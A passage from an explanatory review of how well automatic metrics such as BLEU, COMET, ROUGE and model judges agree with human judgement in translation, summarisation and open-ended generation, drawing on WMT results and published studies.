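With some systems removed, COMET-22 rose by 0.06 and matched BLEU, which barely changed. Metric tuning can therefore explain the whole gap between them in 2025, but not why COMET lost its earlier lead, because the two metrics only tied on the remaining systems. Removing systems also changed the mix of quality in the test, which may have caused some of COMET-22's gain.

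The candidate-only sentinel had the largest gain, 0.11. This suggests that tuned systems had become good at producing text that looks like a highly rated translation, whether or not it matched the source.

BLEU has this advantage because few developers now optimise for it, so its errors have less to do with how systems were built. It would probably lose the advantage if developers started optimising for it again. For now, a team that has tuned its system to COMET gets more independent evidence from BLEU or chrF than from another version of COMET. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

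### The 2026 results

In 2026, WMT changed both the segment-level statistic and the rating method. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the organisers' results for eight language pairs. These results leave out standard BLEU but include spBLEU, which first splits words into smaller pieces using one fixed vocabulary for all languages. In 2025, spBLEU's system-level result was 0.784, close to BLEU's 0.770. The segment-level figures below are for Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which gives more weight to large differences in quality.

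| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | model judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | model judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | overlap metric | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | overlap metric | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | model judge | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | embedding metric | 0.858 | 0.496 |

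As in 2025, the overlap metrics ranked whole systems better than COMET-22 did. For individual segments, the strongest model judges now had a large lead. This fits the view that ties lowered GPT-4.1's score in 2025, but these judges were also newer models, which could also explain the lead. But Llama 3.3 70B, an older model judge, did worse than both overlap metrics on segments.

The system-level figures are higher than in 2025, but they don't show that the metrics improved, because the language pairs and the human rating method had both changed. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) notes that WMT used contrastive ESA for the first time and that its effect on the ratings was unclear beforehand.

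### When the reference is poor

If the reference contains a mistake, a translation that repeats it gets more matches than one that avoids it. In the 2025 human evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues found that the human reference was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In five pairs, people rated the reference translation above every system. In three others, English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, the reference ranked around the middle, for example between 11th and 13th of 19. The table shows how much each metric's system-level agreement with people changed from the pairs with good references to those with poor ones.

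| Metric | Change with poor references |
|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | −0.163 |
| chrF | −0.152 |
| BLEU | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.030 |
| Command R7B | +0.201 |

BLEU lost about five times as much as GPT-4.1, which used no reference. Like BLEU, COMET-22 uses the reference, but it also uses the source, which probably explains its smaller loss.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the groups contained different languages. The pairs with poor references involved translation into Russian, Chinese and German, for which language models have plenty of training text. The other group included Estonian and Icelandic, which have far less. This difference in training text may explain why small model judges such as Command R7B did so much better on the pairs with poor references. It is less likely to explain BLEU's loss, since BLEU isn't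 trained and only needs the text to be split into words.

The problem became more pressing in 2026, when ten of WMT's language pairs had no human reference. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) used machine translation to build references for these pairs and six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, most of them with several prompts. Three learned metrics that need no reference scored the translations, and a program kept one per document, mainly based on its score from one of those metrics, MetricX-24. For 29 documents with low predicted quality, the program used a version that GPT-5.5 had edited.

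People later rated these references alongside the competing systems. Where the program had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reference scored on average at most 2.1 points out of 100 below any of the six strongest systems. Where it had kept one by a smaller open model, the reference scored 14 to 17 points below all six. The strong systems scored about the same on both sets of passages, so the larger gap came from the program choosing the wrong translation rather than from harder passages.

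Even so, the machine-made references worked well for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to rank 30 systems on 1,363 segments that also had a translation written from scratch by a person. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human-written ones. Across all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, it was 0.63 using the machine-made references. They didn't run this test with BLEU, and the closest agreement comes from language pairs that had a human translation anyway.

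Machine-made references can also raise the score of the system that wrote them. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of these references and had the highest chrF score of any system, but people ranked it eighth. BLEU would be open to the same bias, because a system's new output tends to be worded like its earlier output.

Human references aren't a fixed standard either. In the same evaluation, people rated translations written from scratch highest. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged the ratings over segments, but second when they averaged within each document and then across documents. The second method gave speech much more weight because each speech document counted as a single segment.

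### Output in the wrong language

In 2025, some systems produced text in the wrong language, dialect or script. They wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and Serbian in Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic. These systems reached the human evaluation because the automatic metrics the organisers used to select entries hadn't detected a serious problem.

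Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could find the worst translations, those that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the cut-off that best separated these translations from the rest. They reported F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were that bad with the share of bad translations that the metric flagged. Choosing the cut-off using the human scores makes every metric look better than it would in practice.

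| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Source-only sentinel | 76% | 18% | 8% |

BLEU scored 80% for Arabic, only slightly above the 76% for the source-only sentinel, which never receives the translation. Many other metrics also scored exactly 76%. Flagging every translation would give 76% if about 61% of them were bad enough to flag, so BLEU probably did little better than flagging everything.

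The Serbian result is surprising because Serbian in Latin letters shares almost no words with a Cyrillic reference, so its BLEU score should be close to zero and easy to spot. An F1 of 18% means that many acceptable translations also scored low, or that many bad ones scored higher than expected, so a low BLEU score was not a usable way to flag individual bad passages.

Learned metrics can fail more seriously, by scoring fluent text in a related or neighbouring language above a correct translation. Kanojia and colleagues first selected their references by combining the rankings from two learned metrics. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were Indonesian documents misidentified as Malay. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were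 in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

Kanojia and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting a penalty from a candidate's score if the program identified it as being in the wrong language. The program then flagged no documents. The average predicted quality of the chosen translations hardly changed, so the metric's average had given almost no sign of the problem. Anyone comparing systems by BLEU or COMET can first run the same kind of language check on the output.

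### How large a difference in BLEU matters

Suppose a new system has a BLEU score of 31.2 and the old one 30.0. Whether the new system would still score higher on another sample of similar texts is a different question from whether people would find its translations better.

Researchers usually answer the first question with bootstrap resampling. They draw many new test sets at random from the original one, with some passages repeated and others left out, and score both systems on each one. If the new system scores higher on nearly all of them, the difference is statistically significant. The test shows only that the difference in BLEU is not due to which passages were chosen.

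Answering the second question requires human ratings. For every pair of systems in the 14 language pairs with references, Lavie and colleagues tested whether people had rated one system significantly higher. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in human ratings for each difference in BLEU, assuming that this probability never falls as the BLEU difference grows. They fitted a similar curve to the bootstrap results and found the BLEU difference at which each curve reaches 80%.

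| Metric | Difference that is usually significant in the metric | Difference that people usually confirm |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| spBLEU | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The example's 1.2-point improvement would probably pass a significance test on BLEU but is well short of 3.0, which agrees with Mathur and colleagues' findings on gains of 1 to 2 points. Many researchers regard a gain of 0.5 points as meaningful, but that is too small even for the first threshold. Post's experiment with word splitting produced larger changes than that, so an inconsistent setting can produce a "significant" improvement when the translations haven't changed.

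For every metric in the table, not just BLEU, the score difference that people usually confirm is at least three times the difference that is usually statistically significant, and for GPT-4.1 it is about four times. Score differences can't be compared directly across metrics because the scales differ. COMET-22 scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and a difference of 0.017 is about as informative as 3.0 points of BLEU.

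These thresholds depend on sample size. A larger test set would make smaller BLEU differences significant, and more human ratings would do the same for differences in human scores. A 2-point gain that people "didn't confirm" in 2025 may therefore have been a real improvement too small for the study to detect. Lavie and colleagues offer the figures as a guide to what score differences mean and warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

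The thresholds also pool 14 language pairs, and a one-point difference in BLEU may not reflect the same difference in quality in each pair. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations matched for quality across languages. The metrics scored equally good translations differently depending on the language, and their averages across languages disagreed with human judgement. A multilingual system's average BLEU can therefore rise because of a large increase in one language where scores change easily, even if people would notice no improvement in most of the others.

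## Does ROUGE track the quality of summaries?

ROUGE can show which of several similar systems covers more of the content of human-written summaries if the comparison includes about a hundred articles or more. It is a poor guide to whether a particular summary is good, coherent or factually correct. In a 2022 study, it also scored GPT-3's news summaries lower than those of older systems, although readers preferred GPT-3's.

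### What Lin tested

Lin validated ROUGE on the Document Understanding Conference's evaluations of 2001 to 2003. Systems had to summarise news in a set number of words, and each text had two to four reference summaries. The people who wrote these references also scored the systems' summaries for coverage.

In *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, a companion to the paper that introduced ROUGE, Lin (2004) compared systems' average ROUGE scores with their average coverage scores. The table gives the Pearson correlations when ROUGE used all the references.

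| Task | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article in 100 words, 2001 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| One article in 100 words, 2002 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article in 10 words, 2003 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2001 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2002 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Several articles in 100 words, 2003 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

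The correlations are high for summaries of one article and mostly much lower for summaries that combine several. Lin suspected that small samples were part of the reason, because most of the multi-article tasks had only about 30 sets of articles.

Lin repeatedly drew random samples of each system's single-article summaries from 2001 to measure how sample size affects the correlation between ROUGE-1 and coverage. With one summary per system and one reference, the correlation averaged 0.02. It reached 0.60 with 31 summaries and 0.83 with 136. After allowing for sampling error, Lin needed 86 documents to establish a significant correlation when using one reference, and 71 when using three. Lin concluded that one reference is enough to compare systems over many documents, but that several references are needed to find out what is wrong with a single summary.

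Later research relied heavily on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with no fixed summary length and one reference per article, the bullet points published with it. Most systems at the conference picked out sentences from the source, which can miss the main point but rarely misstates a fact. Later neural systems can write fluent new sentences, so they can also invent a name or a number. Coverage was a reasonable stand-in for quality when systems differed mainly in what they selected, but it is a weaker one when they also differ in accuracy.

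### Individual summaries

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested ROUGE on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article had four summaries by neural systems and one reference summary, and five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1 and slightly lower for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

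They also checked how well ROUGE identified good summaries, defined as those that had an average rating of at least 0.5 and ranked in the top two for their article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 marked as good met this definition, and ROUGE-1 missed more than half of those that did. Ignoring ties, at most two of each article's five summaries could count as good, so random picks could have been right up to 40% of the time.

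The test may make ROUGE look somewhat worse than it is. A reference summary compared with itself gets a perfect ROUGE score, however badly readers rate it. The test also used crowd workers as raters, and their ratings of summaries had almost no correlation with experts' ratings in the *SummEval* study. But the result matters because some developers were using ROUGE as a training reward, which requires it to give good individual summaries high scores.

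### Agreement on different qualities

For *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues collected 16 neural systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A summary is consistent if the article supports everything in it.

The experts' agreement was low at first (0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but rose to 0.71 after they rechecked the scores they differed on most. The table shows system-level Kendall correlations with the expert ratings. ROUGE had 11 references per article here, far more than in ordinary use.

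| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.07 means that ROUGE-L ordered about 54% of system pairs correctly for coherence, which is hardly better than guessing. For relevance, the quality closest to what Lin tested, ROUGE-1 ordered about 71% correctly.

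The result for consistency is surprising, because ROUGE never compares the summary with the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that it arose because most of these systems did little rewriting. A summary that copies long passages from an article is usually faithful to it, and the references also reuse much of the article's wording. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since the average length of the copied passages, which is calculated without a reference, agreed with the consistency ratings better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 did. Most systems also scored above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, so much of this ranking depends on small differences.

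Some systems with similar ROUGE scores differed widely in quality. The table compares two neural systems with a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article.

| | First three sentences | Improve-abs | Bottom-Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 0.187 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.361 | 0.373 | 0.382 |
| Coherence | 4.16 | 2.28 | 2.73 |
| Consistency | 4.98 | 3.27 | 4.25 |
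| Fluency | 4.94 | 3.65 | 4.42 |
| Relevance | 4.14 | 3.15 | 3.38 |

Bottom-Up beat the baseline on all three ROUGE scores, but the experts rated it lower on all four qualities. Improve-abs, which was trained with a reward for new wording, matched the baseline on ROUGE-1, but the experts rated it 1.7 points lower for consistency.

### A wrong number

A summary can become much less accurate while its ROUGE score drops only slightly. Suppose an article reports the mayor's plans for a bridge.

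- Reference: "the mayor said on Monday that the new bridge will open in June and cost 40 million pounds"
- Candidate C: "the mayor said on Monday that the new bridge will open in June and cost 90 million pounds"
- Candidate D: "a 40 million pound bridge opens in June, the mayor announced"

| | Candidate C (wrong) | Candidate D (right) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
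| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

Candidate C gives more than double the bridge's correct cost, but 17 of its 18 words match the reference. Candidate D gets every fact right but matches only seven words. Stemming, a common option that removes word endings, would let "opens" match "open" and "pound" match "pounds", raising Candidate D's ROUGE-1 to 0.62, still far below Candidate C's.

The same mistake lowers the score less in a longer summary. If the candidate and the reference both have 50 words, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.02. A system that made such a mistake in every tenth summary would score 0.002 lower on average, or 0.2 points on the usual 100-point scale.

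Many mistakes don't lower a summary's ROUGE score. If a system has a ROUGE-1 of 0.40 and its summaries are as long as the references, 60% of the words in its summaries have no match in the references. If it invents a figure on a point that the reference doesn't mention, correcting the figure doesn't change the score.

### Comparing different kinds of system

ROUGE agrees more with human judges when they, like ROUGE, measure how much of the reference a summary covers. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues broke each of 100 CNN/DailyMail references into about ten short facts. Crowd workers then marked which facts a reader could infer from each system's summary. One reference, about a football match between Bayern Munich and Porto, contained 13 facts. The summary by BART, a neural system, conveyed seven of them, including the score, but not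 that Bayern had reached the semi-finals.

They tested 11 extractive systems, which copied sentences from the article, and 14 abstractive systems, which wrote new ones. Both among the abstractive systems and across all 25, ROUGE-2 agreed with the human scores significantly better than seven other metrics, including the embedding metrics BERTScore and MoverScore. Among the extractive systems, no metric was significantly better than the rest.

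The ranking was different on older summaries from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conferences, where MoverScore and a metric based on the distribution of 2-grams beat ROUGE. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that a metric's success on one dataset may not carry over to another.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that agreement depended on which systems they compared. When they compared only the best few, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human scores among abstractive systems, but in the mixed group every metric's agreement fell and some correlations became negative. These last results come from very few systems, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

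ROUGE was also a good guide to individual summaries in this study, especially extractive ones. This seems to contradict Böhm and colleagues, probably because the two studies asked people different questions. Böhm's raters judged overall quality, while Bhandari's workers checked whether each summary contained facts from the reference summary that ROUGE also uses. They did not mark a summary down for adding a false statement or being hard to read.

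Many researchers came to accept that small differences in ROUGE were unreliable but that differences of about 5 points or more reflected real preferences. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found a case where this failed. They compared three systems:

- BRIO, which its developers had fine-tuned on each dataset, so that it learned to imitate the references
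- T0, a model trained on many tasks, including these datasets
- a version of GPT-3 that received only the article and an instruction to summarise it in a given number of sentences.

For each article, three readers saw all three summaries and chose the best and the worst. The articles were 100 recent ones from CNN and 100 from the BBC. The ROUGE scores come from older articles, 500 from the CNN dataset and 500 from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

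| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, chosen as best | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN, ROUGE-L | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| BBC, chosen as best | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC, ROUGE-L | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |

On BBC articles, ROUGE ranked the three systems in the reverse of the readers' order, with 20 ROUGE points between first and last. The comparison is indirect because the ROUGE scores are for older articles. Goyal and colleagues showed readers new ones, since GPT-3 might have seen the older ones in training, but they noticed no difference in the quality of its summaries between the two sets. Readers clearly preferred GPT-3 overall, though all three agreed on it for fewer than 30% of the articles.

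### Length, copying and poor references

Part of the gap comes from length. If m words match, and the candidate and reference have c and r words, the formula for F1 simplifies to:

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2m / (c + r)

GPT-3's summaries of the BBC articles averaged 27.7 words and BRIO's 20.2, while XSum references average 23.2. Because its summaries were longer, GPT-3 would have scored about 15% lower than BRIO even with the same number of matching words. BRIO's ROUGE-1 was 49.7, so length accounts for about 7 of the 21 points by which GPT-3 trailed it. This estimate is rough because the lengths and the scores come from different articles.

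Extra length doesn't always lower F1. By the same formula, an added sentence raises the score if the share of its words that find a new match is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, that means more than one word in five, and an unimportant sentence might reach this share through words such as "the" and "of". Under the original recall version of ROUGE, adding words can never lower the score, but the word limit at the Document Understanding Conference prevented systems from exploiting this.

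Copying raises a system's ROUGE score when the references are close to the article's wording. In CNN's references, only 17% of the words are absent from the article, so a system that copies the right sentences will match many of them. In XSum, 82% of the references' 2-grams are new, so copying is less useful. GPT-3 reused more of the BBC articles' wording than BRIO did and still scored much lower. The systems with high scores had all been trained on references like those used to score them. T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE on the three datasets it had been trained on, but lost to it on the fourth, which was not in its training data.

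Similarity to a reference summary is a sign of quality only if the reference is good. The experts in *SummEval* rated the CNN/DailyMail references 3.26 for coherence, 4.47 for consistency, 4.79 for fluency and 3.77 for relevance. The baseline that copies an article's first three sentences scored higher on all four. The references are bullet points joined into a paragraph, and some include links or advertise other articles, such as one that ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

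XSum has a different fault, which is that its references can contain details the articles don't support. Its creators removed the first sentence of each article and used it as the reference, even when the rest of the article didn't back it up. A system trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported details. When Goyal and colleagues gave BRIO complete BBC articles, about 30% of its summaries were obviously broken, and they replaced those before showing the summaries to readers. Even so, readers often ranked BRIO last because its summaries were misleading or wrong.

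ROUGE seems to track quality better when its references are better. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the references in well-known news datasets with summaries by freelance writers. ROUGE-L then agreed better with human ratings of faithfulness to the article. A summary that matched the new references was less likely to be repeating a mistake, although ROUGE still couldn't check facts.

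### Settings and software

Like BLEU scores, ROUGE scores depend on settings, such as n-gram length, the choice of recall or F1, and whether to stem words or remove stopwords. In Lin's 2001 multi-article data, removing stopwords raised the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human scores from 0.53 to 0.87.

Studies also disagree about which version of ROUGE best matches human judgement. According to Oliva and colleagues, one study of news summaries found that ROUGE-1 matched it least and ROUGE-4 most, while another found ROUGE-1 best. For scientific articles, a third study favoured ROUGE-3.

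*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE. Most left out settings that a reader would need to reproduce the scores, and many used unofficial software whose errors produced incorrect scores. An evaluator can avoid these problems by rescoring all the systems' outputs with one program and publishing its name, version and settings.

### Where ROUGE is still useful

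ROUGE works best when the references are good, the systems write in a similar style and at a similar length, and the aim is to compare how much of the important content they cover. Under those conditions, it can separate a very weak system from a strong one. A system that summarises the wrong part of an article, or stops after a few words, will match few of the reference's words and so have a low average score. Developers can use a drop in the score between two versions of a system to catch a fault before anyone reads the output.

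ROUGE can sometimes rank stronger systems too. In Bhandari's data, ROUGE-2 was the most reliable of the eight metrics for deciding which of two abstractive systems covered significantly more of the reference. In *SummEval*, large pretrained models such as BART and Pegasus scored highest on most metrics and were among the models the experts rated best.

These results are hard to extend to current language models. Eigler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that overlap metrics correlate at roughly 0.4 with human judgements of summaries, but their own tests on summaries used ratings published in 2023. Those ratings, like Bhandari's, count short facts taken from a reference. A general-purpose model instructed to write summaries resembles GPT-3 in Goyal's study more than the fine-tuned systems on which ROUGE did well. A low ROUGE score for such a model may only mean that it writes differently from the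 reference. To find out whether its summaries are worse, someone would have to read them against the articles.

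## Do overlap scores work when many different answers are good?

Overlap scores work only to a limited extent in open-ended generation, where many very different outputs are good. BLEU and ROUGE can usually distinguish an answer to the question from an answer to some other question, but they are much worse at showing which of two relevant answers is better, or which of two competent systems people would prefer. They match human judgement more closely on tasks that dictate most of what a good answer must contain, such as German law exams.

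### Why one reference matches so few good answers

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a conversation in which one person suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a system's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words, so the system's BLEU score is 0.

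This is a harder problem than the one in the patient leaflet. Candidate B there meant the same as the reference, so a metric that matched synonyms could have given it a higher score. The two replies about the film mean different things, so matching synonyms wouldn't help.

Some simple arithmetic shows how little one reference can reveal. Suppose a question has ten equally good answers. A person writes one of them as the reference and a system gives one, each picked at random. Suppose also that ROUGE is 0.40 when two texts give the same answer, and 0.15 when they don't, because they still share words such as "the". The system's average score is then:

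0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.175

A system that always answers the wrong question would average 0.15, and one that always gives a good answer would average only 0.025 more. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.075, three times that difference, because whether an answer matches the reference is mostly luck.

Even after averaging, detecting small differences in quality takes a very large test. If one system gives a good answer 90% of the time and another 80%, their average scores differ by 0.0025. The test would need more than 6,000 questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

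Overlap scores favour popular answers, and a larger test doesn't remove this bias. If 30% of people give one of the ten answers, a system that always gives that answer averages 0.225, while a system that varies its answers still averages 0.175, even though its answers are just as good.

Extra references help if there are enough to cover the good answers. With ten good answers and ten references, the chance that at least one reference matches the system's answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the average score rises to 0.31 if the metric uses the best match. But with a hundred good answers, ten references produce a match only about 10% of the time, about the same as one reference with ten good answers.

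### Weather forecasts

Even a narrow task can leave writers a lot of freedom. *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) studied offshore oil rig wind forecasts, which use a tiny vocabulary and almost no grammar. In the first experiment, three meteorologists made the references by editing existing human forecasts, and the original forecasts scored 0.95 on BLEU. In the second, the same meteorologists wrote references directly from the weather data for other dates, and the human forecasts scored only 0.23.

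The meteorologists differed in content as well as wording. For the same day, one forecast that the wind would drop to 10 knots or less by late afternoon, while another forecast 5 to 8 knots by evening and below 5 by midnight.

In the second experiment, 14 experienced forecast readers rated texts from seven sources for clarity and accuracy on a seven-point scale. The table shows four of the sources. SumTime is a rule-based system that chooses content and wording. The hybrid version uses SumTime's wording rules but takes its content from human forecasts. The template system fills in fixed phrases.

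| Source | Clarity | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime | 5.04 | 5.07 | 0.19 |
| SumTime hybrid | 4.61 | 3.96 | 0.28 |
| Human forecasters | 4.50 | 4.11 | 0.23 |
| Template | 4.04 | 4.46 | 0.11 |

Readers rated SumTime, a weather forecast generator, first of the seven systems for both clarity and accuracy, but it came fifth on BLEU. Replacing its choice of content with a human forecaster's raised its BLEU score by half but lowered its accuracy rating by more than a point. A reference text contains what one writer chose to say, and readers may prefer different content.

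Across all seven sources, BLEU had a correlation of 0.58 with clarity and −0.28 with accuracy. None of the five metrics that Reiter and Belz tested correlated significantly with accuracy, but with only seven sources, only a very high correlation would have been significant.

Later work on turning data into sentences produced similar results. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) found that overlap metrics and others only weakly reflected human ratings, and that a metric's agreement with people varied with the dataset and the system. In a companion paper, *Data-driven Natural Language Generation* (2017), they report that none of the 21 metrics they tested on three systems correlated even moderately with human ratings of the same sentences. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also reports low agreement on individual sentences, and warns that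 the result depends strongly on whether researchers compare sentences or whole systems, as it does in translation.

### Conversation

Liu and colleagues tested metrics on replies from Twitter conversations and from technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. Some systems picked an existing reply from a collection, and others wrote new ones. Each reply had one reference. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of individual replies.

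| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, n-grams of up to 2 words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, n-grams of up to 4 words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Disagreement among the raters can't explain these low figures. When Liu and colleagues split the raters randomly into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets.

Part of BLEU's modest agreement with human ratings on Twitter also seems to have come from matching stopwords and punctuation. When these were removed, the correlation for the two-word version fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Replies close in length to the reference also scored higher, with an average 1-gram BLEU of 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the rest, but people rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

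Having several references didn't fully solve the problem in conversation. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 Twitter study by Galley and colleagues, in which standard BLEU still didn't correlate strongly with human judgement when each message had several reference replies. A modified version of BLEU that used human ratings of the references reached weak to moderate agreement.

### Long answers

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with paragraph-length answers. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, they used it to show that ROUGE-L, the leaderboard's main measure of answer quality, didn't work.

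Their best version had a ROUGE-L score of 23.4, compared with 20.6 for BART, which answers without looking anything up, and 14.1 for RAG, which retrieves documents first. It also scored higher than answers written by people. But when volunteers compared its answers with the human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. For a version with more varied wording, the figures were 72% and 17%.

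Trivial methods could also beat RAG, such as copying the question over and over or returning the answer to a random question from the training data. For one question about protecting electronics from solar flares, an unrelated answer about internet "fast lanes" scored higher (19.4) than a relevant human answer (18.6).

Long answers make such results possible because any two English paragraphs share many common words, often in the same order. Repeating a question probably raises the score because each repetition adds more common words that can match, and the reference answer is likely to reuse some of the question's terms.

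ROUGE-L did match human judgement in one comparison. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random ones, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and readers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. The system was barely using the documents. It could answer without them partly because at least 81% of the test questions were paraphrases of questions in the training data.

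Human ratings are also less reliable here. Krishna and colleagues found that people struggle to judge long answers, especially technical ones. Still, the preference for the human answers, at around 70%, is too large to dismiss as rater error, and ROUGE-L scored those answers lower.

### Reddit questions with many references

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics with far more references than most evaluations have. It took 11,528 questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum and used every direct reply as a reference, a median of 14 per question. Five fairly small language models (7 to 10 billion parameters) answered each question in under 50 words.

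To find out how much overlap arises by chance, they also scored each question's replies against a model's answer to a different question. The table gives ROUGE-L scores out of 100, averaged over the five models. The first row averages the score over all the replies, which equals the expected score with one reply picked at random as the reference. The second row uses only the best-matching reply.

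| | Answer to this question | Answer to another question |
|---|---|---|
| Average over replies | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Best match among replies | 19.0 | 12.3 |

Using the best score across many references widened the gap from 2.3 points to 6.7. But it also tripled the score for answers to the wrong question, because an irrelevant answer is more likely to resemble one of the references when there are more of them. A score of 12 on this test therefore doesn't show that an answer is relevant, and the same score could mean something else on a test with fewer references.

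For all five models, every version of BLEU and ROUGE scored answers to the right question higher than answers to the wrong one. This was an easy test, however. Three model judges gave the right-question answers an average relevance rating above 4 out of 5, and the wrong-question answers about 1.2.

Telling the models apart was much harder. In Krishnappa and colleagues' comparison, no two models differed by as much as 0.14 standard deviations on single-word BLEU, and the largest difference on ROUGE-L was 0.40 standard deviations. The order of the models also depended on how the scores from different replies were combined, as the ROUGE-1 results show.

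| Model | Average length in words | ROUGE-1, best match | ROUGE-1, average over replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 23.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 23.4 | 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.2 | 8.1 |

Falcon and Qwen, which wrote the shortest answers, ranked first and second on best match but fourth and fifth on the average. A short answer can closely match one short reply, such as the name of a game or a television programme. A longer answer rarely matches any reply that closely, but shares a few words with many of them. Both ways of calculating the metric are reasonable, yet best match ranks Qwen above Llama and the average ranks Llama above Qwen.

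The five models may have been about equally good, so these results don't prove that BLEU and ROUGE missed real differences in quality. Krishnappa and colleagues collected no human ratings, and the model judges also found only small differences between the models, some of which tracked answer length. A proper test would compare models that people had already found to differ in quality.

### Short answers and long ones

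Answer length can also distort overlap scores when a question has a single correct answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 1. A correct 25-word sentence containing "Paris" has only one matching word, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (25 + 1), or about 0.08.

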